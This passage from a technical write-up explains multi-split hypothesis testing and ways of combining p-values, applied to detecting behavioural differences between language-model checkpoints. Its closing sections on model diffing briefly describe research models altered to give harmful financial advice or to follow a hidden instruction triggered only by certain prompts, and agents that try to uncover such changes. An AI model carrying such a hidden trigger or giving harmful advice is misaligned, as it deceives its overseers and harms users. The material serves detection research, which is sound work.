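The extra factor in the adaptive rule comes from a similar calculation. For a fixed γ, the proof bounds the mean of a quantity that equals 1/γ when a p-value is at most αγ and 0 otherwise. That mean is at most α. An analyst who may choose γ afterwards can make this quantity as large as 1/γmin if the p-value is below αγmin, and α/p if the p-value p lies between αγmin and α. For a uniform p-value, the mean of this larger quantity is

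αγmin × (1/γmin) + ∫ (α/p) dp = α + α log(1/γmin) = α(1 − log γmin)

where the integral runs from αγmin to α. Multiplying the result by 1 − log γmin brings the error rate back to α.

### Many features and many splits

The method also controls the FWER over all the features, even though each split may select different ones. In split b, each unchanged feature that the developer selected has a probability of at most αγ/K_b of getting an adjusted p-value of αγ or less. There are at most K_b such features, so the expected number with adjusted p-values that low is at most αγ. Applying Markov's inequality to each unchanged feature and adding the results shows that the expected number of false positives is at most α. The probability of at least one false positive is therefore also at most α.

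A developer who can tolerate some false positives has two other options, both from Meinshausen and colleagues. One is to raise the cut-off to allow, for example, one false positive on average. The other is to control the FDR by applying the Benjamini–Yekutieli rule to the combined p-values, without dividing by J because these p-values are already corrected for multiple tests. With 1,000 features, the FDR cut-off is 0.0067 for a list of one feature and rises in proportion to the length of the list. It exceeds 0.05, the cut-off for FWER control, only if the list has at least eight features. For shorter lists, the FWER version finds at least as many features and gives a stronger guarantee.

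The combined p-value can also give a confidence interval for a feature's mean difference. Dezeure and colleagues explain that the interval contains every value the combined test would not reject. If the combined p-value is twice the median of the splits' p-values, and a single feature is tested in every split, a value belongs to the 95% interval if it lies inside the 97.5% confidence intervals of more than half the splits.

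The error guarantee holds for any number of splits, but with a small number the p-value still depends partly on which splits are drawn. Suppose that the developer tests only for a rise in refusals. Over all possible splits of the 600 items, twice the median p-value is about 0.013. About two thirds of analysts who drew 50 random splits would get a value between 0.009 and 0.019. With 500 splits, that range would narrow to between 0.012 and 0.015. Several hundred splits therefore seem sensible when the selection step takes little compute. Adding splits until the result becomes significant would bring back the problem that fixing B in advance avoids.

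Repeated splitting does not necessarily detect more than a single split. If the developer selects the same 20 features, including refusals, in every split, the median adjusted p-value for refusals is about 0.13. Twice the median is 0.27, and the adaptive rule gives about 0.22. A single split would report the rise in refusals about 30% of the time, but the multi-split method almost never reports it.

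For larger changes, the power gained by combining splits roughly offsets the power lost by doubling the median. In the normal model, with 20 selected features and two-sided tests, twice the median and a single split both reliably detect a change of about 7.4 percentage points. The multi-split method has slightly less power than a single split below that size and slightly more above it.

### Screening in regression and in tests of mean differences

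For regression, Meinshausen and colleagues make the same screening assumption as Wasserman and Roeder, that the selection step keeps every relevant variable. For example, if the selection step dropped length from a regression of rubric scores on response properties, caveats could appear to matter only because longer responses contain more of them. Meinshausen and colleagues also assume sparsity, meaning that the selection step keeps fewer variables than there are observations in the test half, since least-squares regression on that half would otherwise be impossible.

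Dezeure and colleagues call the exact screening assumption unrealistic in practice. The usual argument that the lasso satisfies it requires every non-zero coefficient to exceed some minimum size, and they object that a significance test should not rely on such an assumption about the coefficients it tests. In one of their simulations with groups of highly correlated variables, a multi-split method's false positive rate approached 1 as the correlation increased.

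They also give a bound for imperfect screening. If the selection step misses a relevant variable with probability at most δ in each of B splits, the FWER is at most α + Bδ. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and 50 splits, that is 0.55. For a fixed γ, this bound is too pessimistic. A screening failure can invalidate only the p-values from its own split, so the Markov argument gives a bound of α + δ/γ, regardless of the number of splits. For twice the median (γ = 0.5), that is 0.07.

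A developer who compares mean differences needs neither assumption. The mean paired difference in refusals is the same whether or not the developer also tests length, and its p-value uses only the refusal scores in the test half. The developer can also select more features than there are items, because each feature has its own test.

Selection then affects only power, but the effect can be large. If the developer selects every feature whose z-score is outside ±1.96 in the selection half, about 48 of the 960 unchanged features will pass in each split, and step 4 will multiply every p-value by at least about 50. With a cut-off of ±3, only two or three unchanged features would pass, but the rise in refusals would pass in only about a quarter of splits, so its median p-value would be 1.

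Reusing the same items also reduces power in a less obvious way. Across the 600 prompts, refusals rose by 24. If the selection half contains 16 of that net increase, only 8 remain for the test half. A feature near the selection cut-off therefore tends to be selected in the splits where its test half shows the smallest change. This can make the method miss a change that looks clear in the full data, but it does not create false positives.

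### Evidence from simulations and DNA data

*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* tests the method on three kinds of simulated regression. Two had 100 observations, one with 100 candidate variables and the other with 1,000. The third used real measurements of 4,088 genes in 71 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with an artificial outcome. In each case, 5 or 10 variables were relevant, and they explained between 20% and 94% of the variance (signal-to-noise ratios from 0.25 to 16). Meinshausen and colleagues tried three selection methods based on the lasso, using 50 splits and the adaptive rule with γmin = 0.05.

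The multi-split method usually found slightly more of the relevant variables than a single split did, and it made far fewer false discoveries. The single-split method often exceeded its nominal FWER of 5%, sometimes by a lot, while the multi-split method did so in only a few settings. Using twice the median p-value gave less convincing results, and the paper recommends the adaptive rule as the default.

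With only 50 simulations per setting, an estimated FWER near 5% has a standard error of about three percentage points. The large difference between the methods is credible, but 50 simulations are too few to show that the FWER is at or below 5% in any one setting. The single-split results also show that the theoretical guarantee, which holds for large samples, can fail with 100 observations. The multi-split method probably did better partly because its cautious rule left room for p-values that were somewhat too small, but developers should not count on that margin.

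They also compared the method with the adaptive lasso, a selection method that does not control false positives. The table shows the results for 100 observations and 200 variables, 10 of which were relevant and had equally strong effects.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Relevant variables found, multi-split | Relevant variables found, adaptive lasso | False positives, multi-split | False positives, adaptive lasso |
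|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 2.52 | 0 | 10.30 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 7.46 | 0.02 | 21.70 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 9.96 | 0 | 28.46 |
| 16 | 9.92 | 10.00 | 0.04 | 30.66 |

At a ratio of 4, the multi-split method missed nearly eight of the ten relevant variables, while the adaptive lasso found almost all of them but also selected 28 irrelevant ones. Which method is better depends on how much time and money it takes to follow up a false positive.

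The FDR version performed well when there were fewer variables than observations. Its power was close to that of an ordinary regression on all the data followed by the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, and considerably higher when there were fewer than about 1.5 observations per variable or when the tests were strongly correlated. This advantage comes from fitting smaller regressions, so it would not carry over to separate tests of mean differences.

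The real-data example concerns motifs, short DNA sequences to which a protein might bind. The data contain the protein's binding strength on 287 DNA segments and scores for 195 candidate motifs. The multi-split method identified one motif at the 5% level, and the single-split method identified none. Meinshausen and colleagues consider it likely that the motif is a true binding site, but they had no independent confirmation. The comparison with a single split is weak evidence because, as they argue, another random split might have given a different result.

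### Comparing two populations

*Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (Städler and Mukherjee, 2012) adapts the method to test whether two populations, such as patients with two types of cancer, follow the same statistical model. This problem is closer to comparing checkpoints. The paper's two applications compare regressions, for example of drug sensitivity on gene activity, and networks that describe which genes vary together.

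Städler and Mukherjee divide each population's data into halves. On the selection halves, they choose the relevant parameters three times, once for each population and once for the pooled data. On the test halves, they measure how much better two separate models fit than one shared model. They derive the large-sample distribution of this measure, a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, and use it to compute the single-split p-value. The usual chi-squared distribution does not apply because the shared model is not a special case of the separate ones. They then repeat the split and apply the adaptive rule. There is only one hypothesis, so they do not multiply the p-value by the number of selected parameters.

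Their paper prints the extra factor as 1 − γmin instead of 1 − log γmin. At γmin = 0.05, that makes the factor 0.95 instead of 4. This looks like a misprint, not an error in their calculations, because they report several combined p-values of 1 and the printed formula can't give a p-value above 0.95.

Each setting had 500 simulations, with 50 splits per simulation. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test, which uses all the data and all the parameters, produced far too many false positives even with a moderate number of variables. The single-split test had a false positive rate above 5% in two of the regression settings, probably because 200 observations per population were too few for the large-sample approximation. The multi-split version had a much lower false positive rate. A permutation test, which compares the observed difference with differences between randomly relabelled groups, kept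 false positives at the 5% level, as expected. It was more powerful than multi-splitting with few variables and less powerful with many.

On real data, they used 500 splits to compare how the activity of 100 genes relates to the effect of the cancer drug panobinostat in different cancers. The combined p-value was 0.022 for skin cancer against blood cancers, 0.040 for lung cancer against blood cancers, and 1 for lung against skin cancer. The permutation test gave 0.220, 0.464 and 0.918 for the same comparisons, in the same order. For skin against blood cancers, the single-split p-values ranged from 0 to 1, although most were small.

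Städler and Mukherjee suggest that the permutation test lacked power, which fits their simulations. The evidence is still modest, because they made three comparisons and a Bonferroni correction would raise the smallest p-value to 0.066. In another comparison, of the gene networks in lung and colon tumours, both methods gave p-values of practically zero.

As a check, they pooled the two groups in each comparison, randomly divided the pool into two artificial populations, and ran the procedure again. Every combined p-value was 1. This "back-testing" could have revealed a serious error in the procedure, but a few random divisions cannot show that the false positive rate is below 5%. A developer can run a similar check on two checkpoints by randomly swapping their responses on each item, and repeat it hundreds of times to estimate how often the procedure reports a difference that does not exist.

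### Using resampling instead of a worst-case correction

Vesely, Goeman and Finos (2022), in *Resampling-Based Multisplit Inference for High-Dimensional Regression*, keep the repeated splits but combine scores instead of p-values. On each test half, they score each variable's association with the outcome after accounting for the other selected variables. They then add each variable's scores over all the splits and standardise the total.

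To find how large the total would be by chance, the method randomly flips the signs of the observations' contributions to the scores and recomputes the total many times. An observation that appears in several test halves gets the same sign in all of them. The recomputed totals therefore reflect the overlap between splits, so the test does not need a factor that guards against every possible kind of dependence. The method saves time by not repeating the selection step for each set of signs, but its proof relies on the screening assumption.

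Their simulations show how much this assumption matters. They ran 1,000 simulations per setting, first with an idealised selection step that always kept the relevant variables. Using the *Bacillus subtilis* gene data with five relevant variables and 50 splits, the method had an FWER of 4.8% and found 3.9 of the five on average. A faster approximation had the same FWER and found 3.4. On these data, the approximation was more powerful than the 2009 method at every signal strength they tried. With simulated variables, it was more powerful wherever it controlled the FWER, but it failed to do so when the variables were highly correlated, unless the signal was very weak.

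When Vesely and colleagues replaced the idealised selection with the lasso, the approximate method's error rate exceeded 5% on the gene data at every sample size from 30 to 70, and in some settings with simulated variables. More power is of little use if the error rate is wrong, and no real selection method can guarantee that it keeps every relevant variable.

They then analysed the real outcome in the gene data, the bacterium's production of riboflavin (vitamin B2). The 2009 method and the approximate method, each with 100 splits, both identified only one gene, *yxlD*. By combining the scores over all 4,088 genes, Vesely and colleagues concluded with 95% confidence that at least four genes affect production, although this analysis could not identify which ones.

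## Other ways to combine the p-values, and what they cost

Twice the median is one of many rules that combine several valid p-values for one hypothesis into a single valid p-value, whatever the dependence between them. It belongs to a family that Rüger proposed in 1978, whose rules divide the γ-quantile of the p-values by a γ fixed in advance. The family ranges from Bonferroni's rule applied to the splits (γ = 1/B), which multiplies the smallest of B p-values by B, to the largest p-value (γ = 1).

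Other rules multiply a mean of the p-values by a factor large enough to keep the result valid. In *Combining p-values via averaging*, Vovk and Wang (2020) give a multiplier of 2 for the arithmetic mean and e (about 2.72) for the geometric mean. The harmonic mean's multiplier grows with the number of splits, B, and e log B is enough for three or more splits. In *Combining exchangeable p-values*, Gasparin, Wang and Ramdas (2025) give the harmonic mean a multiplier of log B + log log B + 2, which is smaller for ten splits, at 5.14. Means that give more weight to the smallest p-values need larger multipliers.

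The table applies these rules to the ten adjusted p-values from the previous section, which ran from 0.001 to 1.

| Rule | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 10 × 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Harmonic mean | 5.14 × 0.0062 | 0.03 |
| Twice the median | 2 × 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 × 0.033 | 0.09 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 × 0.195 | 0.39 |

All five results are valid if the developer chose the rule beforehand. They differ because each rule is sensitive to different splits. The two largest p-values, 0.6 and 1, make up 82% of the sum used to compute the arithmetic mean, so the eight smaller ones have little effect on it. In the harmonic mean, the p-value of 0.001 alone makes up 62% of the sum of reciprocals. The geometric mean lies between these two means because it depends on the ratios between p-values.

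This matters a great deal for the multi-split method, which gives a feature a p-value of 1 whenever the selection half misses it. If more than 2.5% of splits give a p-value of 1, twice the arithmetic mean cannot be 0.05 or less, however small the other p-values are. Bonferroni's rule isn't affected by these large p-values, but it gets stricter as the number of splits grows. It did best here with ten splits, but with 200 the smallest p-value would have to be 0.00025 or less.

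### Why many splits can detect less than one

The multipliers protect against the worst possible dependence. Guo and Shah consider averaging z-scores over splits, where each z-score is standard normal under the null hypothesis. They show that for some kinds of dependence, comparing the average with the usual critical value of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 10% instead of 5%, even though the average has a variance of at most 1. Doubling the critical value to 3.29 makes the test valid under any dependence, but very insensitive.

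The next table compares these methods in the normal model used earlier. The comparison is for one feature fixed in advance, one-sided tests at 5%, a very large number of splits and a correlation of one half between the z-scores of any two splits.

| Rule | False positive rate | Power, 3.2-point change | Power, 4.8 points | Power, 6.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 5% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
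| Twice the median | 0.3% | 33% | 77% | 97% |
| e × geometric mean | 0.2% | 31% | 76% | 97% |
| Twice the arithmetic mean | 0.03% | 14% | 55% | 90% |
| Average z-score above 3.29 | Under 0.001% | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Average z-score, exact critical value | 5% | 75% | 97% | Over 99% |

The last two rows use the same statistic and differ only in the critical value. Guo and Shah also found cases in their applications where a single split beat the worst-case rules. A developer can recover the lost power by using what is known about the dependence between splits, or by estimating that dependence.

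### Exchangeable p-values and running minimums

The p-values are dependent, but they are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order. Exchangeability holds because, once the data are fixed, the developer draws each split afresh at random and applies the same procedure to it. It requires no assumption about the items, but it would fail if the developer changed the selection rule halfway through or sorted the p-values before combining them.

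Gasparin and colleagues prove that assuming exchangeability does not make any additional symmetric rules valid, where a symmetric rule is one that ignores the order of the p-values. Shuffling any set of p-values makes them exchangeable, and it does not change the result of a symmetric rule. A symmetric rule that is valid for all exchangeable p-values must therefore be valid for all p-values.

Their improved rules use the order in which the splits were drawn. For the arithmetic mean, the analyst computes twice the mean of the first p-value, of the first two, of the first three and so on, and reports the smallest result:

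P = 2 × the smallest value of (p₁ + … + pₘ)/m for m from 1 to B

The geometric mean, the harmonic mean and Rüger's rule have similar versions, with the same multipliers as before. The combined p-value is never larger than the original rule's, because the last step in the sequence applies the original rule.

Taking a minimum over many attempts usually invalidates a p-value, so it is worth seeing why it does not here. Take the running version of twice the median with no limit on the number of splits, and let q be the share of all possible splits that give a p-value of α/2 or less. The rule rejects if, at any point in the sequence, at least half of the p-values so far are that small. The first one is with probability q. If it is not, the count of small p-values starts one behind the count of large ones, and the standard formula for a random walk gives a probability of q/(1 − q) that it ever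 catches up. For q below one half, the total probability of rejection is

q + (1 − q) × q/(1 − q) = 2q

Under the null hypothesis, q averages at most α/2 over datasets, because each single-split p-value is valid. The false positive rate is therefore at most α.

The extra power comes from datasets with q below one half, which the ordinary rule never rejects and the running version rejects with probability 2q. In the refusal example with 20 selected features, about one split in five gives an adjusted p-value of 0.025 or less, so the running version detects the rise in refusals in about 40% of sequences. A single split detects it about 30% of the time, and twice the median almost never does. In the normal model, the running version has a false positive rate of 4.9%, and its power is 61%, 91% and 99% for the three changes in the table, higher than that of a single split in each case.

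The drawback is that the p-value lottery returns. The running result is never more than twice the first p-value, so a lucky first split can be enough to make the result significant. If the ten example p-values arrive in increasing order, the running version of twice the mean gives 0.002, and if they arrive in decreasing order, it gives 0.39. In a random order, it is 0.05 or less about 57% of the time, close to the 60% chance with one randomly chosen split. Even if two analysts each used an unlimited number of splits, they would still disagree about 21% of the time in the normal model with a change of 3.2 points, compared with 33% for single splits.

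Gasparin and colleagues point out that the analyst can stop drawing splits at any time, for example when the combined p-value stabilises, which is useful when each split requires paid calls to a language model. But the running minimum can only fall, so it will settle in every sequence of splits, and two analysts' sequences can settle at different values. The rule best suits a developer who publishes the random seed beforehand and cares more about power than about whether a colleague with another seed would agree.

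### Averaging e-values

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) defines an e-value as a non-negative test statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. Large e-values are evidence against it. By Markov's inequality, an e-value reaches 1/α with probability at most α under the null, so an e-value of 20 or more is significant at the 5% level.

E-values are convenient for repeated splits because their average is also an e-value, with no multiplier needed. This holds however the splits depend on each other, since the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. Averaging p-values requires a multiplier because a p-value's validity depends on how often it falls below a threshold, and the average can do so more often than any single p-value.

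For example, if a split's z-score is standard normal under the null hypothesis, then exp(2.5z − 3.125) has an expected value of exactly 1. A z-score of 2.5 gives an e-value of 23. In the normal model, averaging these e-values over a very large number of splits gives a power of 40%, 83% and 98% for the three changes, somewhat higher than doubling the median p-value does. Markov's inequality is still conservative here, with a false positive rate of 0.5% when 5% is permitted. This e-value relies on the z-score being close to normal far into the tail, and a few splits with large z-scores dominate the average, so it takes many splits to stabilise.

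A developer who has only p-values can convert them to e-values with a calibrator, a decreasing function whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One such function is 1/(2√p). Applying it to the ten example p-values gives an average e-value of 4.6, equivalent to a p-value of 0.22. The conversion weakens the evidence because the function has to work at every significance level.

Gasparin and colleagues show that the standard rules for combining p-values all amount to averaging e-values from calibrators designed for one level α. For the arithmetic mean, the e-value is

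E = (2/α) × max(0, 1 − p/α)

If the mean p-value is at most α/2, the average of these e-values is at least 1/α. By Markov's inequality, the false positive rate is then at most α, so twice the mean is a valid p-value.

It also reveals a flaw in the rule. The e-value is zero for any p-value above α, so a p-value of 1 should count no more against a finding than one of 0.06, but it counts far more in twice the mean. An analyst can instead report the smallest α at which the average e-value reaches 1/α. For the ten p-values this gives 0.071 instead of 0.39, with the same guarantee. The geometric rule's e-value is −log(p/α), with negative values set to zero, divided by α. The same change lowers that rule's result from 0.09 to 0.038. Most of the disagreement between the two rules in the first table therefore came from how they treat p-values that are too large to be evidence.

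### The Cauchy rule and its weaker guarantee

The Cauchy rule, which is popular in genomics, converts each p-value to tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back. If the p-values are uniform and either independent or identical, the average follows a standard Cauchy distribution exactly, so the rule has no multiplier.

For other kinds of dependence, the guarantee is only approximate. In *On the Universal Calibration of Heavy-tailed Combination Tests*, Chakraborty, Guo and colleagues (2025) study a fixed number of p-values under a broad class of dependence structures as the significance level approaches zero. In that limit, the Cauchy rule's false positive rate does not exceed the nominal level and is often below it. The false positive rate of the harmonic mean without a multiplier matches the nominal level exactly, and it is the only rule of its type for which this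 holds under every dependence structure in the class.

This result is compatible with the growing multiplier that Vovk and Wang require for the harmonic mean. Chakraborty and colleagues fix the dependence and then let the level shrink, while the multiplier guards against a worst case that can be different at each level and for each number of splits. A developer who uses 200 splits and a level of 5% is far from the limit, so the theorem is encouraging but doesn't guarantee anything in that setting.

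The Cauchy rule also handles p-values of exactly 1 badly, and the multi-split method produces them very often. A single 1 converts to minus infinity, which makes the combined p-value 1 regardless of the other splits' p-values. Capping p-values just below 1 avoids this, but the result then depends on an arbitrary choice of cap. Replacing the 1 among the ten example values with 0.99 gives a combined p-value of 0.007, while replacing it with 0.999 gives 0.016.

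### Estimating the dependence between splits

The last row of the power table shows what a developer could gain by knowing the exact critical value for the average z-score. Guo and Shah estimate it from the data with a method they call rank-transformed subsampling. With 600 items and 200 splits, it works as follows:

1. Compute the z-score for each of the 200 splits of the full data, and average them.
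2. Draw many smaller samples of items. The recommended size is n/log n, here 93 items, and the default settings give 600 such subsamples.
3. On each subsample, repeat the entire procedure with 200 new splits, including the selection step. This produces a table of 600 rows and 200 columns.
4. Rank all 120,000 z-scores together, and replace each one with the standard normal quantile that corresponds to its rank.
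5. Average each row. Reject the null hypothesis if the average from step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the row averages.

The rows show how strongly z-scores from different splits of the same data vary together, which is the missing information. Step 4 is needed because, if the checkpoints really differ, the subsamples contain the difference too. A true effect that gives an average z-score of 2.5 on the full data gives about 1.0 on a subsample of 93 items, and without step 4 the critical value would rise by about that much. Ranking restores the standard normal distribution that the z-scores as a whole would have under the null hypothesis, but keeps the dependence within each row.

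The guarantee holds in large samples and requires independent items, exchangeable splits and a single-split statistic with a known, continuous distribution under the null hypothesis. The multi-split method's adjusted p-values do not meet the last condition because many of them equal exactly 1. The method with this guarantee is better suited to a single overall test per split, such as a test of whether a classifier can tell the two checkpoints apart.

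In Guo and Shah's simulations, which tested whether three means were all zero, the method had nearly the same power as a test using the true critical value. Two runs of the method on the same data gave contradictory results less than 5% of the time, compared with up to 30% for single splits. They also applied it to the activity of 1,000 genes in 111 kidney tumours of three known subtypes, testing whether a group of samples forms more than one cluster. The combined test clearly separated every pair of subtypes, whereas the p-values from single splits were so scattered that two of the subtypes were hard to tell apart.

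An extension lets the analyst try several ways of combining the results from the splits, such as taking the average or the most extreme value, and keep the best, using the same subsamples to correct for that choice. In simulated clustering problems, the average was more powerful for one type of data and the extreme value for another, and the extension matched the better one in each case. A developer who does not know whether a change will show up in most splits or only a few could use the extension instead of guessing which method to choose.

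The main drawbacks are computing time and small subsamples. Step 3 runs the selection step 120,000 times, so using a paid language model to write the hypotheses would be too expensive. Each test half of a subsample has only about 46 items, and in the refusal example only three or four of those would have changed. Guo and Shah acknowledge that 1,000 observations give only about seven non-overlapping subsamples, and that the method works better in practice than their theory can explain.

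### A central limit theorem for repeated splits

In *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, Bruno Fava instead averages the estimates from all the splits and proves that the average is approximately normal in large samples, even though the splits share data. If each test set is half of the data, the variance of the average over M random splits is 1 + 1/M times what it would be if the whole sample were used for testing, so one split doubles the variance and 50 splits increase it by 2%. Repeated cross-fitting, which uses every item for testing in turn, does not increase the variance.

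Fava used survey data on 319 households in Accra, Ghana, to predict which would be poor 13 years later. The poverty rate was 7.6 percentage points higher in the third of households with the highest predicted risk than in the third with the lowest. His method gave a p-value of 0.023 for this difference, while doubling the median p-value gave 0.228. Both methods used the same set of more than seven million splits, so the gap between the two results reflects the methods and not the random choice of splits.

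The learned step can be arbitrarily complex under the theorem, but it must converge to a fixed limit as the sample grows. Fava also warns that normal confidence intervals can be too narrow when an analyst compares two trained models. If both models converge to the same predictor, their errors on each observation become identical, and the variance of the difference shrinks to zero faster than the formula assumes. He therefore first tests whether the new model beats the baseline in any split, using the estimated correlations between splits. If that test does not reject, he extends the interval to include zero.

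The specific problem behind this warning, two trained models converging, does not arise when a developer compares two checkpoints, because the checkpoints are fixed before the splitting begins and do not become more alike as the developer adds items. If the selection step chooses a feature, the relevant variance is that of the feature's paired differences, which stays above zero as long as the checkpoints score differently on some share of items.

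The requirement of a fixed limit can fail when nothing has changed between the versions. Suppose the developer uses the selection half only to decide whether to test for a rise or a fall in refusals. If the true change is zero, some halves will suggest a rise and others a fall, no matter how many items there are. The average over splits is then not normal, even in large samples. A one-sided test at a nominal 5%, using the normal critical value, rejects about 5.9% of the time. This error is small, but the selection step here chooses between only two directions, and the error might not stay small when the step chooses among 1,000 features.

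The original warning does apply if the developer trains a model to predict which checkpoint wrote a response and compares its squared error with the error from always answering "50%". When the checkpoints behave identically, a well-trained predictor also converges to 50%. Fava's adjusted interval covers this case, so the developer should use that interval or a rule based on single-split p-values.

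### How many splits are enough

For rules that ignore the order of the splits, adding splits makes the result less dependent on the random seed. Ritzwoller and Romano base a stopping rule on this. The analyst chooses a bound and an error rate, then adds splits until the estimated variation due to splitting is low enough. If another analyst ran the same procedure on the same data, the chance that the two results differed by more than the bound would be approximately the error rate.

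For a simple average, a standard calculation gives the approximate number of splits. If single-split results have standard deviation s across splits of the same data, two analysts who each average B splits will differ by more than ξ only 5% of the time when

B = 2 × 1.96² × s² / ξ²

In the refusal example, the z-score has a standard deviation of about 0.64 across splits. Two analysts need roughly 300 splits each to keep their averages within 0.1 of each other, and four times as many to keep them within 0.05. Stopping this way avoids the problem of adding splits until the result is significant, because the decision to stop depends on the variation between splits and not on the size of the effect.

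Fava instead takes the number of splits as given and calculates how much larger a second analyst's p-value might be. Suppose the combined z-score is 2.0, for a one-sided p-value of 0.023, and the difference between two analysts' z-scores has a standard deviation of 0.3. The second analyst's p-value then has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.066, so the finding might not be significant with a different seed. Using nine times as many splits would reduce the standard deviation to 0.1 and the 0.066 to 0.033. As a safe minimum, he suggests repeating the split 0.1n times, which is 60 for the 600 items here.

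Both methods measure only the variation from splitting, and adding splits does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of items. In the normal model with a true change of 3.2 points, two analysts who average very many splits of the same 600 items will almost always agree. If each collected 600 new items instead, they would reach different conclusions about 37% of the time, even with the exact critical value. Agreement between analysts also does not make a p-value valid, because if the single-split p-values are too small, extra splits only bring every analyst closer to the same wrong answer.

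## When each split produces a different hypothesis

The multi-split method combines a feature's p-values across splits, which only works if every split selects from the same list of features. If a language model instead reads each selection half and writes hypotheses from it, one split might produce "checkpoint 2 is more cautious" and another "checkpoint 2 adds disclaimers". These are different measurements, and the method has no rule for combining their p-values.

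The developer could treat every possible sentence as a feature. The error guarantee would still hold, because its proof depends only on how many hypotheses each split tests, not on the length of the full list. But the procedure would have almost no power. A sentence that appears in one split out of 50 has a p-value of 1 in the other 49, so its combined p-value is 1 under twice the median. Under the adaptive rule, a sentence can be significant only if it appears word for word in at least three splits. If it appears in only three, all three adjusted p-values must be 0.00075 or less.

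### Dictionaries of features

Model diffing is the automated search for differences between models. Some methods, such as Pope and colleagues' pipeline, produce free text. Others measure the entries of a fixed dictionary, which usually comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

A language model represents each piece of text as a long vector of numbers, called activations. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. An SAE is a small neural network that rewrites the vector as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary, which it learns from many examples. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the standard version. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of coefficients z, a decoder D reconstructs h from z, and training minimises the average of

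‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and it pushes most coefficients to zero. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE feature. Researchers usually label a feature by asking a language model what the passages that activate it most strongly have in common.

To compare two checkpoints, a developer can feed both sets of responses to a third model that already has an SAE and record which SAE features are active in each response. Each feature then has a paired difference of +1, 0 or −1 on every item, as refusal does. The features were fixed before the comparison, so all splits select from the same list of features.

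Training a new dictionary on each selection half would bring back the original problem. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the SAE features stay the same when only the random seed changes, and that rare features are the least stable. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives a more encouraging result for a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary from the activations of two models. A feature for Chinese Communist Party rhetoric reappeared in all five runs, and one for American exceptionalism in four of five. However, the researchers picked these two from thousands of candidates, so they may be much more stable than a typical feature.

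Crosscoders can also report differences that are not real. Fine-tuning may change the direction in which a model represents a concept, and Barez and colleagues warn that current methods cannot distinguish this from a new concept. *Diff Mining* (2026) first compares the two models' scores for possible next tokens on a reference corpus, which requires no learned features. It then summarises the differences as a set of representative tokens.

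### Free text against a fixed dictionary

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) is the first direct comparison of the two approaches using only the models' responses. Both methods generated hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and the researchers evaluated those hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

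In the free-text method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses. A clustering algorithm groups similar descriptions, and the language model summarises each group as one hypothesis. The method discards a group unless at least 65% of its descriptions attribute the behaviour to the same model. This filter is weak, since a group of 20 descriptions that each picked a model at random would pass about 26% of the time. The held-out prompts are therefore important.

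The SAE method selects the features whose activation frequencies differ most between the two models. A language model then relabels these features and summarises them as 40 hypotheses. Because these hypotheses are also free text, a developer who wants to aggregate p-values over splits should test the SAE features instead of the summaries.

For each held-out prompt, a judge model receives both responses in random order and picks the one that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. The verdict is +1 if the judge picks the expected model's response, −1 if it picks the other and 0 if it picks neither. Kempf and colleagues call the share of verdicts that are non-zero the frequency f, and the share of those that are +1 the accuracy a. The verdict is a paired difference, and its mean is f(2a − 1).

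They separate frequency from accuracy because very different hypotheses can have the same mean. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model has a mean of 0.1, as does one that appears on every prompt and identifies the right model 55% of the time. With 500 independent prompts, the evidence is stronger for the rare behaviour, which has a z-score of 7.5, compared with 2.2 for the common one.

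The first comparison involved a Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods found that it gave harmful advice. This hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 prompts. If the two models were equally likely to give the more harmful answer, the chance of all 17 verdicts matching the hypothesis would be 1 in 131,072. Only the free-text method reported that the fine-tuned model's answers were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the other model's 496.

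The second comparison used two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods found that the newer version used more tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of responses containing them rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The free-text method described this as presenting "organized and structured information", while the SAE method pointed to the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table. Only the SAE method explicitly reported more mathematical notation, which had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%.

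In a third comparison, both methods missed the intended change in a Gemma model that other researchers had trained to assume its user is female. The model's responses to these prompts rarely showed this assumption.

Overall, the two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the free-text method described behaviour at a higher level. Three pairs of models are too few to show that either method is generally better. A fixed dictionary makes aggregation easier but can miss a change that no single entry describes, such as shorter answers.

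### Agents that choose their own prompts

In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind described diffing agents, which write their own prompts instead of using a fixed set. An agent has up to ten turns to question both models and is instructed to assume they are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. Fifty runs on each pair of models produced nearly 50 findings. One was that Gemini 3 Flash, when asked for a story about a "brave" member of some profession, always wrote about a man and often called him Elias Thorne. Gemini 2.5 Flash used various names and wrote about both men and women.

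The researchers also gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts. The agents were better at finding the changed behaviour than at working out which prompts triggered it. One agent correctly reported that the model's Python indentation had changed but missed that this happened only when the prompt mentioned an animal.

An agent's finding has no ordinary p-value, because the agent decides what to ask next, and when to stop, after seeing earlier responses. To test the finding validly, the developer would need to write down the behaviour and the type of prompt, then draw new prompts of that type. When the two models were identical, the agents rarely reported a difference. The researchers expect that using separate agents to generate and validate hypotheses would reduce false positives further.

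### What the developer can claim

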